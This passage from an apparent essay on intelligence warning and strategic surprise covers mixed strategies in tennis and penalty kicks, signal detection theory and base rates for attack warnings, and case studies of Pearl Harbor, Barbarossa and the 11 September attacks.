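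Governments are not always this patient. In 2010 China cut off exports of rare-earth metals, which electronics makers need, after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler. Japan released the captain within three days, but importing countries then invested in other supplies so that China couldn't cut them off again. Axelrod and Iliev think China would have done better to save the threat for a more important dispute. A defender who watches small disputes can sometimes catch an opponent making this mistake, but Axelrod and Iliev warn against judging vulnerability by what happens when the stakes are low or moderate.

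Governments can sometimes reduce the danger without improving their analysis. Axelrod points out that a treaty can divide a withdrawal or an arms reduction into stages with roughly equal stakes, so that no stage is important enough to justify using up a means of surprise.

### How well people choose at random

The minimax theorem's guarantee holds only for players who can randomize their choices properly, and in laboratory games people usually can't. In 1987 the game theorist Barry O'Neill had students repeatedly play a card game that required unpredictable choices between a joker and number cards. *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) reanalyzed their 5,250 decisions and found that they clearly departed from equilibrium.

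Professional athletes have more practice and stronger incentives. In tennis, the server aims to the receiver's left or right, and the receiver tries to guess which. If both play the equilibrium, the server should win equally often with either serve. Walker and Wooders, in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001), tested this on ten important matches between top men. They treated each combination of server and side of the court as a separate game. Of the resulting 40 games, they could reject equal win rates in only one. But even these players switched direction too often to be random. People trying to be random tend to do this, apparently because repeating a choice feels like a pattern.

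Gauriot and colleagues tested the theory much more thoroughly, with nearly 500,000 serves from over 3,000 matches. Men's win rates fitted the theory closely, while women's fitted less well overall but well when the receiver was highly ranked. Both men and women switched direction too often. For a server who goes left and right equally often overall, the chance of following a serve to the right with another should be 50%, but the estimates imply 41.8% for men and 34.1% for women. A receiver who always expected a switch would therefore be right about 58% of the time against such a man and 66% against such a woman. Still, the previous serve gives only about 0.02 bits of information about the man's next serve and 0.07 about the woman's, out of the 1 bit needed to predict it with certainty.

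Studies of penalty kicks in football give similar results. One study of 459 kicks in the French and Italian leagues found that kickers and goalkeepers broadly behaved as the theory predicts. Another, of 1,417 kicks, compared how often 22 regular kickers scored when shooting left and right, and found a statistically significant difference for only two. These tests are weaker than the tennis ones because a kicker usually faces a different goalkeeper each time.

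*Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024), however, rejects equal win rates for most of the elite players it studies. Its analysis includes serves aimed at the receiver's body and allows for "muscle memory", the possibility that repeating a serve makes it easier to hit or to return. The paper estimates that Rafael Nadal could have raised his chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5% by choosing serve directions optimally. Tennis scoring magnifies small advantages, so a server who goes from winning 50% of points to 55% goes from winning 50% of games to about 62%. The estimate assumes that Djokovic wouldn't adjust, and Anderson and colleagues don't recommend the strategy to players, because receivers would eventually learn it. Still, the result suggests that a better analyst could find weaknesses that even world-class players miss,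 at least until the opponent reacts.

Machine learning has found only modest patterns so far. In *Predicting Tennis Serve Directions with Machine Learning*, Zhu and Naikar (2026) trained models on individual players' past serves, using the score, earlier results and estimates of fatigue. The models correctly predicted which of three directions a player would serve about 49% of the time for men and 44% for women, compared with 33% for random guessing. Much of the improvement may come from knowing a player's favourite directions. Roger Federer, for example, rarely served to the body. An optimal mixed strategy can also favour one direction, so these results don't show that the players were making mistakes.

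An analyst has much less data than this in war. A professional tennis player serves about 100 times in a match, while a general may plan only one or two invasions in a career. A general who worries about being predictable can also roll a die. Poker programs already compute mixed strategies and choose randomly from them, without the human urge to switch.

### Preparations and perfect intelligence

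A random choice stays hidden only until preparations for it leave traces. The choice of site is a mystery until the attacker tosses the coins, and then it becomes a secret that trucks moving towards A may reveal. Tennis players practise using the same motion for every serve, and the receiver has less than half a second to react to a first serve, but an army may need weeks to move its fuel and bridges. The army can delay the toss or prepare for both sites, but either will probably make the attack slower or more expensive.

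The raiding game shows how valuable such traces can be. Suppose a defender has a source that names the right site 90% of the time, whichever site the attacker has chosen. By following the source, the defender cuts its average loss from 0.75 to 0.15. If the attacker learns how good the source is, it should strike A three times in four instead of one time in four, but this raises the defender's average loss only to 0.25. Without the source, better reasoning could not have reduced the loss below 0.75, so the entire improvement comes from more evidence.

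Weisiger, a political scientist, argues that even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant portion of the time in war, because opponents adopt mixed strategies. This is true in the raiding game, where the defender guards the right site only 37.5% of the time when both sides play their best strategies. But how often a perfect intelligence would lose in a real war depends on the payoffs and the evidence it could get. Weisiger also expects that an AI better than people on average might have blind spots that opponents could exploit, much as people once exploited chess programs that could look only a few moves ahead.

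The argument assumes that opponents "quickly learn to avoid predictability", which is a lot to expect of an army. Tennis players get immediate feedback on thousands of serves and still switch direction more often than they would at random, while generals get little practice at choosing invasion routes. A general would also have to accept a random draw that selected the plan the staff liked less, and keep the preparations from revealing the choice. Governments that follow established doctrine, or whose leaders have strong preferences, may be much easier to predict than the theory suggests.

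Weisiger's main example is the German conquest of France in 1940. Germany deceived the Allies about where its main attack would come, but if French and British generals had understood the plan sooner and sent forces to the Ardennes, they could have cut off and encircled the attacking army. Weisiger concludes that an AI advising Germany might have found the best gamble, but it would still have been a gamble. That seems right, but the example offers less support for unpredictability as a defence. Germany had chosen its route before the attack began, so the route was a secret that a better analyst on the French side might have discovered in time.

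## Base rates, false alarms and the threshold for warning

Analysts who watch a border week after week have to decide how strong the evidence must be before they warn of an attack. Signal detection theory describes this choice. It grew out of the wartime problem of spotting aircraft on radar, and doctors and psychologists now use it too.

Suppose an analyst reduces each week's evidence to a single score, which rises with signs such as troop movements and cancelled leave. Scores are usually low in quiet weeks and high in weeks that end in an attack, but a military exercise can produce a high score and hidden preparations can produce a low one. On a graph, the scores form two overlapping bell curves, one for quiet weeks and one for attack weeks. The analyst picks a threshold and warns whenever the score is above it.

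A warning followed by an attack is a hit, a warning with no attack is a false alarm, and an attack with no warning is a miss. Lowering the threshold turns some misses into hits, but it also adds false alarms, because more weeks without an attack score above it.

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the share of attacks caught against the share of quiet weeks that raise an alarm, with one point for each possible threshold. Someone who warned at random in 30% of weeks would catch 30% of attacks and raise an alarm in 30% of quiet weeks, so guessing produces a diagonal line. The less the two bell curves overlap, the further the ROC curve rises above that line.

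McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, recommends signal detection theory to intelligence agencies because it separates accuracy from the choice of threshold. A government can catch more attacks by lowering its threshold for warning, even if its analysts are no more accurate. McClelland suspects that thresholds often move after a well-known mistake. In May 1987 the crew of the USS Stark tracked an Iraqi jet in the Persian Gulf without treating it as hostile, and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors. The next year the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Experiments show that people change their thresholds when the consequences of errors change, but it's a guess that the attack on the Stark contributed to the Vincennes's mistake.

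Investigators who study only a missed attack can't easily tell whether the analysts misread the evidence or had a high threshold for warning.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose attacks happen in one week per thousand on any given border, and a warning service watches 100 borders for 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years. Counting each border's weeks separately, it will see about 100 weeks with an attack and 99,900 quiet ones. If its analysts catch 95% of attacks and raise a false alarm in 5% of quiet weeks, they will give about 95 correct warnings and 5,000 false ones, so an alarm will be right about 2% of the time. If they cut the false alarm rate to 0.1% and still caught 95% of attacks, they would raise only about 100 false alarms, and an alarm would be right about 49% of the time.

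Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The first alarm has a likelihood ratio of 95 divided by 5, or 19, which raises the odds of attack from 1:999 to 19:999. The same alarm is much more informative in a crisis. If months of quarrelling have already raised the odds to 1:9, the alarm raises them to 19:9, a probability of 68%.

Counting how often analysts are right is a poor way to judge them when attacks are this rare. An analyst who never warned of anything would be right in 99.9% of weeks and miss every attack. Computer models can have the same problem. *The geometry of conflict* (2026), which forecasts deaths in armed conflicts, notes that a model trained only to minimise its error is unlikely to predict a new conflict, because forecasting such a rare event is too likely to increase it.

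Civil wars pose a similar problem, because they start in only about 2% of country-years. In *Why we fail to prevent civil wars*, Mueller and Rauh (2016) describe a model that uses the topics of newspaper articles to forecast civil wars a year ahead. It can catch almost 90% of outbreaks with a false alarm rate of 20%. That looks good on an ROC curve, but only about one in 12 warnings would be correct. For rare events, *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?* (2016) recommends the precision-recall curve instead, which shows the share of warnings that are correct rather than the false alarm rate.

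### What better inference buys

Better inference moves the two bell curves apart. Their separation is the distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out the scores in each curve are. The table assumes the same 100 borders and 1,000 weeks, and a threshold at which 0.1% of quiet weeks raise an alarm.

| Separation (standard deviations) | Attacks caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is right |
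|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 100 | 12% |
| 3 | 46 | 100 | 32% |
| 4 | 82 | 100 | 45% |

Suppose the file contains four independent indicators, such as rail traffic and hospital construction, each with a separation of 2. An analyst who relies on one of them will catch 14% of attacks. Separation grows with the square root of the number of indicators, so an analyst who combines all four correctly will have a separation of 4 and catch 82%. The improvement comes entirely from better inference, though it depends on the indicators being independent.

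Even a perfect analyst can't get a separation above 4 from this file. Catching 95% of attacks at the same false alarm rate takes a separation of about 4.7, so the analyst would need at least two more indicators as good as the others.

According to *Common indicators hurt armed conflict prediction* (2025), progress in predicting civil conflict may depend much more on finding new indicators than on extracting the "(minuscule) signal" in the common ones. However, the common indicators describe background conditions, whereas an intelligence file should contain much more specific evidence.

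### When to warn

The best threshold depends on the costs of the two kinds of error. Let p be the probability of attack after considering the evidence, and F the cost of a false alarm, including lost work and training. Let M be the cost of a miss, meaning the extra damage an attack does when nobody has warned of it. Warning has an average cost of (1 − p) × F, and staying silent has an average cost of p × M. The analyst should therefore warn when

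p ÷ (1 − p) > F ÷ M.

The left side is the revised odds of attack, which equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. So the rule can also be written as

likelihood ratio > prior odds against attack × F ÷ M.

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) gives a slightly more general version that also includes the benefits of correct decisions. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived it in 1954.

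M depends on what a government can do with a warning. The CIA's *Strategic Warning* quotes a 1966 US estimate that intelligence would probably reveal a Soviet intent to attack only a few hours ahead, if at all. A warning that late prevents little of the damage to a country that needs two days to prepare, so M is small.

Two competent governments can set very different thresholds for the same evidence. Suppose that both have analysts with a separation of 3, and that each is attacked in one week per thousand. The first government has a mountain range between its border and its cities, and considers a miss 10 times as bad as a false alarm. It should warn when the probability of attack exceeds about 9%. It would then catch 49% of attacks and raise a false alarm about once every 16 years. The second government's capital is an hour's drive from the border, and it considers a miss 1,000 times as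 bad as a false alarm. It should warn when the probability exceeds 0.1%. It would then catch 93% of attacks but raise three or four false alarms a year.

A better analyst could give both governments more accurate probabilities, but can't decide for them how much disruption is worth accepting to avoid a disaster. In *The Intelligence of Stupidity*, Chan (1979) similarly argued that efforts to improve warnings must consider the policies they serve as well as their accuracy.

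Some governments want to be nearly certain before they act. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* argues that the promise of unambiguous warning gives policymakers a false sense of security, and the figures here are consistent with that. If either government waited until it was 99% sure, its analysts would catch only about 1% of attacks. Even with a separation of 4, they would catch only about 19%.

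### Warning now or waiting

An analyst who isn't sure can also wait for more evidence, at the risk of warning too late. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018) built a model of this choice in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*. They applied it to the US Navy's War Plans Division in the ten days before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941.

The model starts with probabilities for where Japan's aircraft carriers would strike next. Blum and Paté-Cornell based these on what American officers wrote at the time. After talks between the two countries broke down and Japanese task forces were reported to be forming, the model gives Manila Bay in the Philippines an 85.5% chance of being the target and Oahu 9.5%. It then divides the Pacific into triangles and estimates how the carriers would move between them every 12 hours, depending on their target and the urgency of their orders.

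The main evidence is radio silence. The Americans last attributed radio signals to the carriers on 26 November, and naval intelligence took the silence that followed to mean that the carriers were still in home ports. But carriers crossing the open ocean would probably have been silent too. The model gives silence an 80% chance both in home waters and on the open ocean, so silence doesn't help tell them apart. The chance is only 50% near a likely target and 20% around the Japanese-held islands, where heavy radio traffic was normal. Each silent day therefore makes it less likely that the carriers have already gone to Manila, and shifts probability towards a delayed attack there or an immediate one on more distant Oahu.

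Every 12 hours, the model compares the expected cost of an alert now with that of an alert at each later time. Waiting brings more evidence, and the model discounts later costs by 1.5% a day because American commanders wanted time to prepare for war. But an alert for Oahu is useful only if it comes at least two days before the attack. The analyst warns if the expected cost is lowest now, and otherwise waits for the next signal and repeats the calculation.

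The model issues an alert for Oahu on 2 December, five days before the attack, although its estimated probability of an attack there is very low. Even on 6 December, the estimated probability of an attack on Oahu within a week is only 2.5%. The model still issues the alert because Blum and Paté-Cornell assumed that missing an attack on Oahu would be 100,000 times as bad as issuing an alert. Under the simple rule above, a probability of just 1 in 100,000 would then justify a warning.

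This is weak evidence that a better analyst would have saved the fleet. Blum and Paté-Cornell found no record of how American commanders weighed these consequences, so they chose the figures themselves, and they acknowledge that the result is very sensitive to those figures. They also tested the model on only one crisis, which they knew had ended in an attack. With a threshold that low, commanders might have sent the fleet to sea in many other weeks.

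The starting probabilities matter too. If the model starts with all the targets equally likely, the chance of an attack on Manila Bay by 11 December falls from 71% to 16%. Blum and Paté-Cornell point out that their model can't detect wrong starting probabilities or warn of a crisis that nobody has imagined. With the probabilities they used, even flawless updating would have left Manila the more likely target. The case for an alert came from comparing a small probability with an enormous loss, and a decision maker could also have made that comparison.

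### Opponents, prevented attacks and unprecedented events

An opponent can move the two bell curves, which signal detection theory usually treats as fixed. Suppose the curves are 3 standard deviations apart and the threshold allows false alarms in 0.1% of quiet weeks. The opponent then starts holding large exercises and putting its forces on alert all year round, which raises the average score of quiet weeks by one standard deviation. If the defender keeps the same threshold, its false alarms rise from one every 19 years to about one a year. If it raises the threshold enough to keep the original false alarm rate, it catches 14% of attacks instead of 46%. The opponent can achieve a similar effect by concealing its preparations well enough to lower the scores of attack weeks by the same amount.

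A government that heeds a warning may prevent the attack, which makes the warning look false. In the example with 100 borders and a separation of 3, the analysts give 46 correct warnings and 100 false ones. If mobilising deters half of the 46 attacks, the records will show 23 correct warnings and 123 false alarms, so 16% of the warnings will seem correct instead of 32%. When no attack followed Israel's alert of May 1973, it was hard to know whether the warning had been false or the alert had deterred an attack.

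A forecast can be reasonable even if the event doesn't happen. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) describes a model that predicted violence in parts of north-eastern Nigeria in 2015, but little occurred there because the army had begun a major offensive against the armed group Boko Haram. The paper argues that the long-term risk remained, so resources sent to such places might not be wasted.

Base rates can be hard to estimate, partly because they depend on which cases the analyst counts. Mueller and Rauh (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, found that the chance of deadly fighting breaking out in a given month is close to 40% just after a conflict ends, about 0.5% after two years of peace and around 0.2% after ten. A better analyst may be able to choose more relevant cases, but some events have no precedent.

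If a border has been quiet for 1,000 weeks, the true weekly chance of attack could be 1 in 10,000 or lower, but it could also be as high as 3 in 1,000, which would still leave about a 5% chance of seeing no attacks in that time. Suppose analysts with a separation of 3 and a false alarm rate of 0.1% raise an alarm. The probability of attack is then about 4% if the weekly chance is 1 in 10,000 and 58% if it is 3 in 1,000. The government may not need to know which is right if it can take a cheap precaution, such as moving aircraft into shelters. A precaution that costs less than a twenty-fifth of the damage it would prevent is worth taking in either case.

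## Pearl Harbor, Barbarossa and 11 September: what the files contained

After a surprise attack, investigators usually reopen the files to find out what evidence the analysts had and how they interpreted it. The investigators can bring together documents that were in separate offices at the time. But they know what happened next, so they can't easily judge how the evidence looked beforehand.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this effect, called hindsight bias, in 1975. People read a short account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average. Another group read the same account with an added sentence stating that the British had won, and gave it 57%. Readers who were falsely told of a different outcome thought that outcome more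 likely. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth also had students forecast the results of President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972. When the students believed an event had happened, they later tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had.

Post-mortems also supply only half of a likelihood ratio. Suppose embassies burned their papers before eight of the last ten attacks. If embassies also burned papers in 1% of similar crises that ended peacefully, the ratio is 80, and burning papers is a strong warning sign. If they did so in 40% of those crises, the ratio is only 2. Investigators seldom collect the rate for peaceful crises, because few governments order inquiries into them. Grabo adds that successful warnings may go unnoticed even within a government.

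### Whether failures are inevitable

Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, gave three reasons why no reorganisation can end intelligence failures. Evidence is ambiguous, people are ambivalent in judging it, and reforms made after one disaster decay before the next. Betts also thought that most proposed cures, such as appointing a devil's advocate or always assuming the worst, create new problems as they solve old ones.

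Betts's notes give two examples of the difficulty. In the Cyprus crisis of 1974, American decision makers concentrated on the latest raw reports and neglected finished analysis. Before the Yom Kippur war a year earlier, officials had disregarded warning signs because finished analysis played down the chance of war. A rule of trusting the analysts more would have helped in 1974 but done harm in 1973.

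Betts blamed the major failures mainly on leaders, who often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. He kept to this view in a later book, *Enemies of Intelligence*. According to a review by Dujmovic (2007), Betts expected better analytic procedures to bring only marginal improvement. He also pointed out that analysts can reason well and still be wrong.

Dahl (2013) replied in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* by comparing failures with successes. He found that governments prevent attacks when they have precise, tactical-level intelligence and leaders willing to act on it. His main example is the Battle of Midway in June 1942. American codebreakers had learned that Japan planned to attack the island, and Admiral Chester Nimitz believed them and set an ambush.

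Betts and Dahl disagree less than it first appears, since Betts argued that some attacks will always succeed and Dahl explained why others fail. Both doubted that better analysis of the same evidence would make much difference. But precise intelligence often comes from good analysis. Before Midway, the codebreakers suspected that "AF" in Japanese messages meant the island. To test this, they had its garrison report by radio, without encryption, that its water plant had broken down. A Japanese message soon reported that AF was short of water, which gave the codebreakers their precise warning.

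### Pearl Harbor

When Japanese aircraft attacked the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii on 7 December 1941, the Americans had been reading Japan's most secret diplomatic messages for over a year. Their codebreakers had solved the cipher, known as Purple, by September 1940, according to *Breaking of JN 25* (Oleson, 2021). In November 1941 they learned that Tokyo had given its negotiators in Washington until the 29th to reach an agreement, after which things were "automatically going to happen". In early December they read orders for Japanese embassies to destroy their codes.

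American analysts were right about the timing. *Uncertain Oracle* recounts that Army and Navy intelligence predicted an attack on 30 November or 7 December, but expected it in Malaya, Singapore, Borneo, Guam or the Philippines. On 27 November the Navy sent its Pacific commanders a war warning.

American officers had also warned that Japan might raid Hawaii. In December 1940 Rear Admiral Claude Bloch, the naval commandant there, cautioned that Japan would probably strike first with an air attack on Pearl Harbor, according to *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*. The next month, E-International Relations notes, the Navy's chief war planner drafted a letter calling a surprise attack on the fleet or its base "easily possible". In March 1941 two senior officers in Hawaii wrote that a fast Japanese raiding force might arrive without any warning from intelligence. But by November most analysts were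 writing about South-East Asia. That month naval planners were still using an Army list of places that Japan might try to seize, which did not mention Hawaii.

The most suggestive item in the file was a message of 24 September 1941, which the Americans had translated by 9 October. Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which warships lay in each, noting any that were tied up side by side. A pilot planning a bombing run would want to know this. But Tokyo was also asking about ship movements at Manila, Panama and ports on the American west coast, apparently in less detail. Officers in Washington attributed the request to Japanese thoroughness or to plans for sabotage, and didn't pass it to the commanders in Hawaii.

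Suppose an analyst in October thought there was a 5% chance that Japan would begin a war with a raid on Pearl Harbor. If Japan would send such a request 80% of the time when planning a raid, and 20% of the time when only keeping track of the fleet, the likelihood ratio is 4. The odds of a raid rise from 1:19 to 4:19, a probability of about 17%. The message deserved much more attention than it got, but it shouldn't have convinced anyone that a raid was coming.

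Wohlstetter blamed the surprise at Pearl Harbor on noise and on how the government had scattered the evidence. Some signals were lost among signals that pointed to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. Bureaucracy delayed some, and security rules kept others from the people who needed them. For example, the Navy didn't pass its war warning, or its knowledge that Japanese diplomats were burning codes, to the Army's intelligence staff in Hawaii.

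Much of the evidence for a southward advance was accurate, and Japan attacked Malaya and the Philippines within hours of the raid on Hawaii. Analysts who saw troop convoys heading south were right about the convoys, but they treated the possible attacks as alternatives, when Japan could carry them all out at once. Blum and Paté-Cornell deliberately built the same mistake into their model of the crisis, which allows the Japanese carriers only one target and includes little about what the rest of the navy might do. The model's probabilities imply a 95% chance that the carriers would attack American forces somewhere, yet analysts at the time kept naming Thailand, Malaya or the Dutch East Indies as the most likely targets.

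Japan also hid its carriers. They kept radio silence while stations on land transmitted false traffic, and on 1 December the navy changed its radio call signs. Daily American reports of no indication of fleet movement strengthened naval intelligence's mistaken belief that the silent carriers were still at home. Blum and Paté-Cornell suggest that the reports' writers may have meant only that they didn't know whether the fleet had moved, but a reader could easily conclude that it hadn't.

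The decisive fact, the target, wasn't in any message the Americans could read. Tokyo hadn't told its diplomats in Washington about the raid, so even a perfect reading of the Purple messages wouldn't have revealed it. The Japanese navy used a different code, which the Americans intercepted but could hardly read at the time. Parker, in *A New View of Pearl Harbor*, concludes from later decryptions of these intercepts that naval analysts might have predicted the attack if they had been able to read them, and blames a shortage of codebreakers. Hanyok (2008), in *Catching the Fox Unaware*, attributes the surprise mostly to Japanese radio silence and deception, which seemed to confirm that the Japanese fleet was waiting for the Americans to come to it, as it had in decades of exercises.

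Parker and Hanyok could both be right, since a navy can send revealing orders before it begins radio silence. If Parker is right, the Americans had already intercepted much of the missing evidence in encrypted form. A more capable codebreaker could have read it, so better inference might have helped more at Pearl Harbor than the diplomatic file suggests.

Using only the readable messages, a better analyst could have told the commanders in October that Japan was unusually interested in the harbour. By 2 December, with negotiations over and the carriers missing, such an analyst might have put the chance of a raid at 10% or 20%. According to the National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor*, a postwar congressional committee reported that with more imagination "someone should have concluded" that Pearl Harbor was a likely point of attack. "Likely" seems too strong, but even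 a 10% chance would have justified long-range air patrols and readier guns.

The commanders had already been warned, but the Army commander, General Walter Short, feared sabotage and had the aircraft parked close together so that guards could watch them, which made them easy targets from the air. Alerts in June 1940 and July 1941 had come to nothing, which probably made this warning less convincing. At about 7 a.m. on the day of the attack, less than an hour before the first bombs fell, two radar operators reported a large formation of aircraft. An officer told them not to worry because he was expecting American bombers.

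In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), the economist Thomas Schelling counted such lapses as part of surprise itself. His list includes dangers that everyone assumes somebody else is taking care of. It also includes people who can't act until they are sure the moment has come, and an estimate of 10% or 20% could not have made anyone sure.

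### Barbarossa

The file on Barbarossa, Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, was much fuller. *What Stalin Knew* (Steury, 2006), a review of a book by the retired CIA officer David Murphy, cites a count of 87 separate, credible warnings that reached Stalin in 1940 and 1941. Soviet agents reported from Berlin on the invasion plans up to the attack, while about three million soldiers gathered near the border.

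The number of warnings about Barbarossa exaggerates how clear the evidence was. Steury points out that German troop movements in July 1940 weren't necessarily related to an attack, and that Stalin had no particular reason to trust warnings from Churchill or Roosevelt. Churchill was already fighting Germany and would have gained enormously if the Soviet Union entered the war. Agents also reported several invasion dates that passed without an attack, partly because Hitler postponed the invasion from the middle of May. By June, anyone inclined to doubt a new date could point to the earlier ones that had been wrong.

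Germany supplied explanations for the troops it couldn't hide. One was that they were in the east to stay out of range of British bombers and to help disguise an invasion of Britain. Murphy reprints two letters in which Hitler apparently gave Stalin this explanation, though some historians may question whether they are authentic. Another story, which Germany let Soviet spies hear, had more influence in the last weeks. In this story, the army was there to back up an ultimatum in which Hitler would demand grain, oil or territory. If that were true, Stalin would have time to negotiate.

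The story that Germany would issue an ultimatum explained the troops as well as an invasion did, so reports of new divisions barely changed the odds of an attack. An account on the website Weapons and Warfare describes how the German deception campaign filled Soviet files with reports predicting war and others predicting blackmail. Stalin was right that his intelligence was full of disinformation, but he couldn't tell which parts were false and dismissed whatever he preferred not to believe.

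*Codeword Barbarossa* (Whaley, 1973) used the case to challenge Wohlstetter's view that surprise happens because analysts can't pick out the signals from the clutter. Whaley argued that the victim had a clear but false picture. Weighing each item more carefully can help an analyst sort through clutter, but an analyst with a false explanation that fits nearly everything has to look for the few observations it fits badly.

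The lack of an ultimatum was such an observation. Suppose that at the start of June an analyst thought invasion and extortion equally likely, and judged that if Germany planned extortion, it had a 10% chance of making its demand on any given day. Under extortion, the chance of hearing nothing would then be about 35% for ten days and 11% for 21 days. If Germany planned to attack without a demand, silence was certain. So the probability of invasion should have risen from 50% to about 74% by 10 June and 90% by the evening of the 21st. The silence would be weaker evidence if the analyst expected Germany to wait until its army was fully in place before making demands, as an extortioner reasonably might.

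The British dismissed early rumours of a showdown as wishful thinking, and for much of the spring they too expected Germany to make demands first. But on 12 June Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee concluded that Hitler had decided to attack. The committee had different evidence from Stalin's, including decrypted German messages, so the comparison is only rough, but it suggests that a better analyst in Moscow could have considered an invasion probable at least ten days ahead, and would have had good reason to prepare for one earlier.

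Stalin's intelligence chiefs made that harder. Ivan Proskurov, who headed military intelligence until 1940, insisted on telling Stalin the truth and was shot in October 1941. His successor, Filipp Golikov, suppressed or altered reports that contradicted Stalin's beliefs, and prospered. In March 1941 Golikov sent Stalin a summary that included a fairly accurate outline of the German plan, but he concluded that reports of a war that spring were probably disinformation.

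Steury nonetheless thinks that Soviet intelligence served Stalin well and that Stalin alone was responsible for ignoring it. Stalin was convinced that Hitler wouldn't attack before settling the war with Britain, and he feared that mobilising might provoke the attack he hoped to avoid. He even let German aircraft fly reconnaissance missions deep into Soviet territory. His fear of provocation had some basis, because a false alarm could have started a war. But some precautions, such as dispersing aircraft and camouflaging airfields, carried little risk of provocation, and German pilots destroyed much of the Soviet air force on the ground on the first day.

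Hitler misjudged his opponent too. A year later he told the Finnish commander, Marshal Mannerheim, that if anyone had told him the Soviet Union could start a war with 35,000 tanks, he would have called them crazy. He added that he would have invaded anyway. His error concerned Soviet capability, and his intelligence services had served him badly.

### 11 September

On 11 September 2001, nineteen members of the Islamist group al-Qaeda hijacked four American airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in Pennsylvania after its passengers fought back. Nearly 3,000 people died. A national commission investigated, and its 2004 report describes several pieces of evidence that different offices had held.

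In January 2000 the CIA tracked an al-Qaeda suspect, Khalid al-Mihdhar, to a meeting in Malaysia and learned that he had an American visa. In March it learned that another man from the meeting, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. Officials didn't put either man on the government's watchlist until late August 2001. By then both were in the United States, and an FBI agent who had just begun looking for them didn't find them before the 11 September attacks.

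On 10 July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix, Kenneth Williams, wrote a memo to headquarters about the number of suspected extremists taking flying lessons in Arizona. He suggested that Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's leader, might be sending students to American flight schools, and proposed that the FBI check such schools nationwide. The managers he addressed it to didn't see it before 11 September. None of the students it named was among the hijackers.

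On 16 August immigration agents working with the FBI in Minneapolis arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who had been paying for lessons on a Boeing 747 simulator despite having little flying experience. Local FBI agents suspected a hijacking plot and wanted to search his laptop. FBI headquarters thought the agents hadn't linked him closely enough to a foreign power or terrorist group to get a warrant. CIA director George Tenet heard about the case in a briefing titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly".

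President George W. Bush received a briefing on 6 August titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". It mentioned suspicious activity consistent with preparations for hijackings, but most of it was about earlier plots, and it gave no date, place or method of attack. It was one of more than thirty items about bin Laden or al-Qaeda in the president's daily briefings that year, and the first to focus on an attack inside the United States. That summer's threat reports had mostly concerned targets overseas.

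Al-Qaeda relied on concealment much more than deception. Only a few people knew the whole plan, and most of the men recruited to control the passengers didn't learn the details until shortly before the attack. Mohamed Atta, who led the hijackers, seems to have chosen the date only in the second half of August. A spy among the plotters in July could have revealed that they meant to crash airliners into buildings, but not when.

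A better analyst with access to every office's files could have seen by late August 2001 that two al-Qaeda operatives were in the United States, that a suspected extremist was learning to fly airliners, and that an FBI agent had predicted something similar. There were also precedents for using an aircraft as a weapon. In 1994 Algerian hijackers had seized an Air France jet, apparently intending to crash it in Paris, and the next year a captured plotter in the Philippines had described a plan to fly a plane into CIA headquarters. The analyst could reasonably have called a hijacking plot in the United States likely and a suicide attack possible, but could not have learned the targets, the date or the names of most of the other hijackers from those files.

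Such an estimate could still have been very useful if it had led to a more urgent search. Al-Hazmi and al-Mihdhar used their own names and bought their plane tickets in the last week of August. The Commission thought that, with more resources and a different approach, investigators might have found them, and that detaining them might have derailed the plot. It thought that prompt FBI action on the Phoenix memo wouldn't have exposed the plot, but might have led officials to take Moussaoui more seriously.

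The 9/11 Commission considered a lack of imagination the most important failure. It noted that analysts hadn't studied how terrorists might use a hijacked plane as a weapon, or worked out what preparations to look for. It also criticised agencies for sharing information only with people who could show they needed it, since nobody could know in advance who would need the Phoenix memo.

Dahl disputes the emphasis on imagination and argues that precise intelligence matters more. Betts similarly called the main intelligence failure before the 11 September attacks the "insufficient collection of unambiguous information". However, imagination can help with collection. An official who had seriously considered a suicide hijacking would have had a reason in 2000 to ask flight schools about students like Moussaoui, and the answers would have included some of the hijackers.

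### Inference, evidence, dispersal or response

The Soviet failure before Barbarossa was mainly a failure to respond, made worse by bad inference at the top. Soviet agents had collected enough for a good analyst to expect an invasion, but Stalin decided which analysts to believe, and he had made it dangerous to contradict him. A superintelligent adviser in Golikov's post would have needed to persuade Stalin as well as infer correctly that Germany would invade.

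More of the evidence was missing at Pearl Harbor. Analysts misread the harbour message and the silent carriers, but without those mistakes they would still have seen a raid only as a serious possibility, not as the most probable opening move. To be confident of the target, the Americans needed to read the Japanese naval code or find the fleet. The response also failed, since the commanders could have taken more precautions against an air attack with the warnings they had.

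Before the 11 September attacks, the most damaging problem was that relevant information was scattered across the government, which is hard to class as a failure of either evidence or inference. The Phoenix memo would have been new evidence to an agent in Minneapolis, but the government as a whole already had it, so combining it with the rest was a matter of inference. An AI that could read every agency's files might therefore gain a great deal without reasoning better than the people it replaced, but only if the agencies gave it access. Officials restricted access in 1941 and 2001 partly to protect their sources and, in the FBI's case, to keep intelligence separate from criminal investigations, and those reasons would also apply to an AI.

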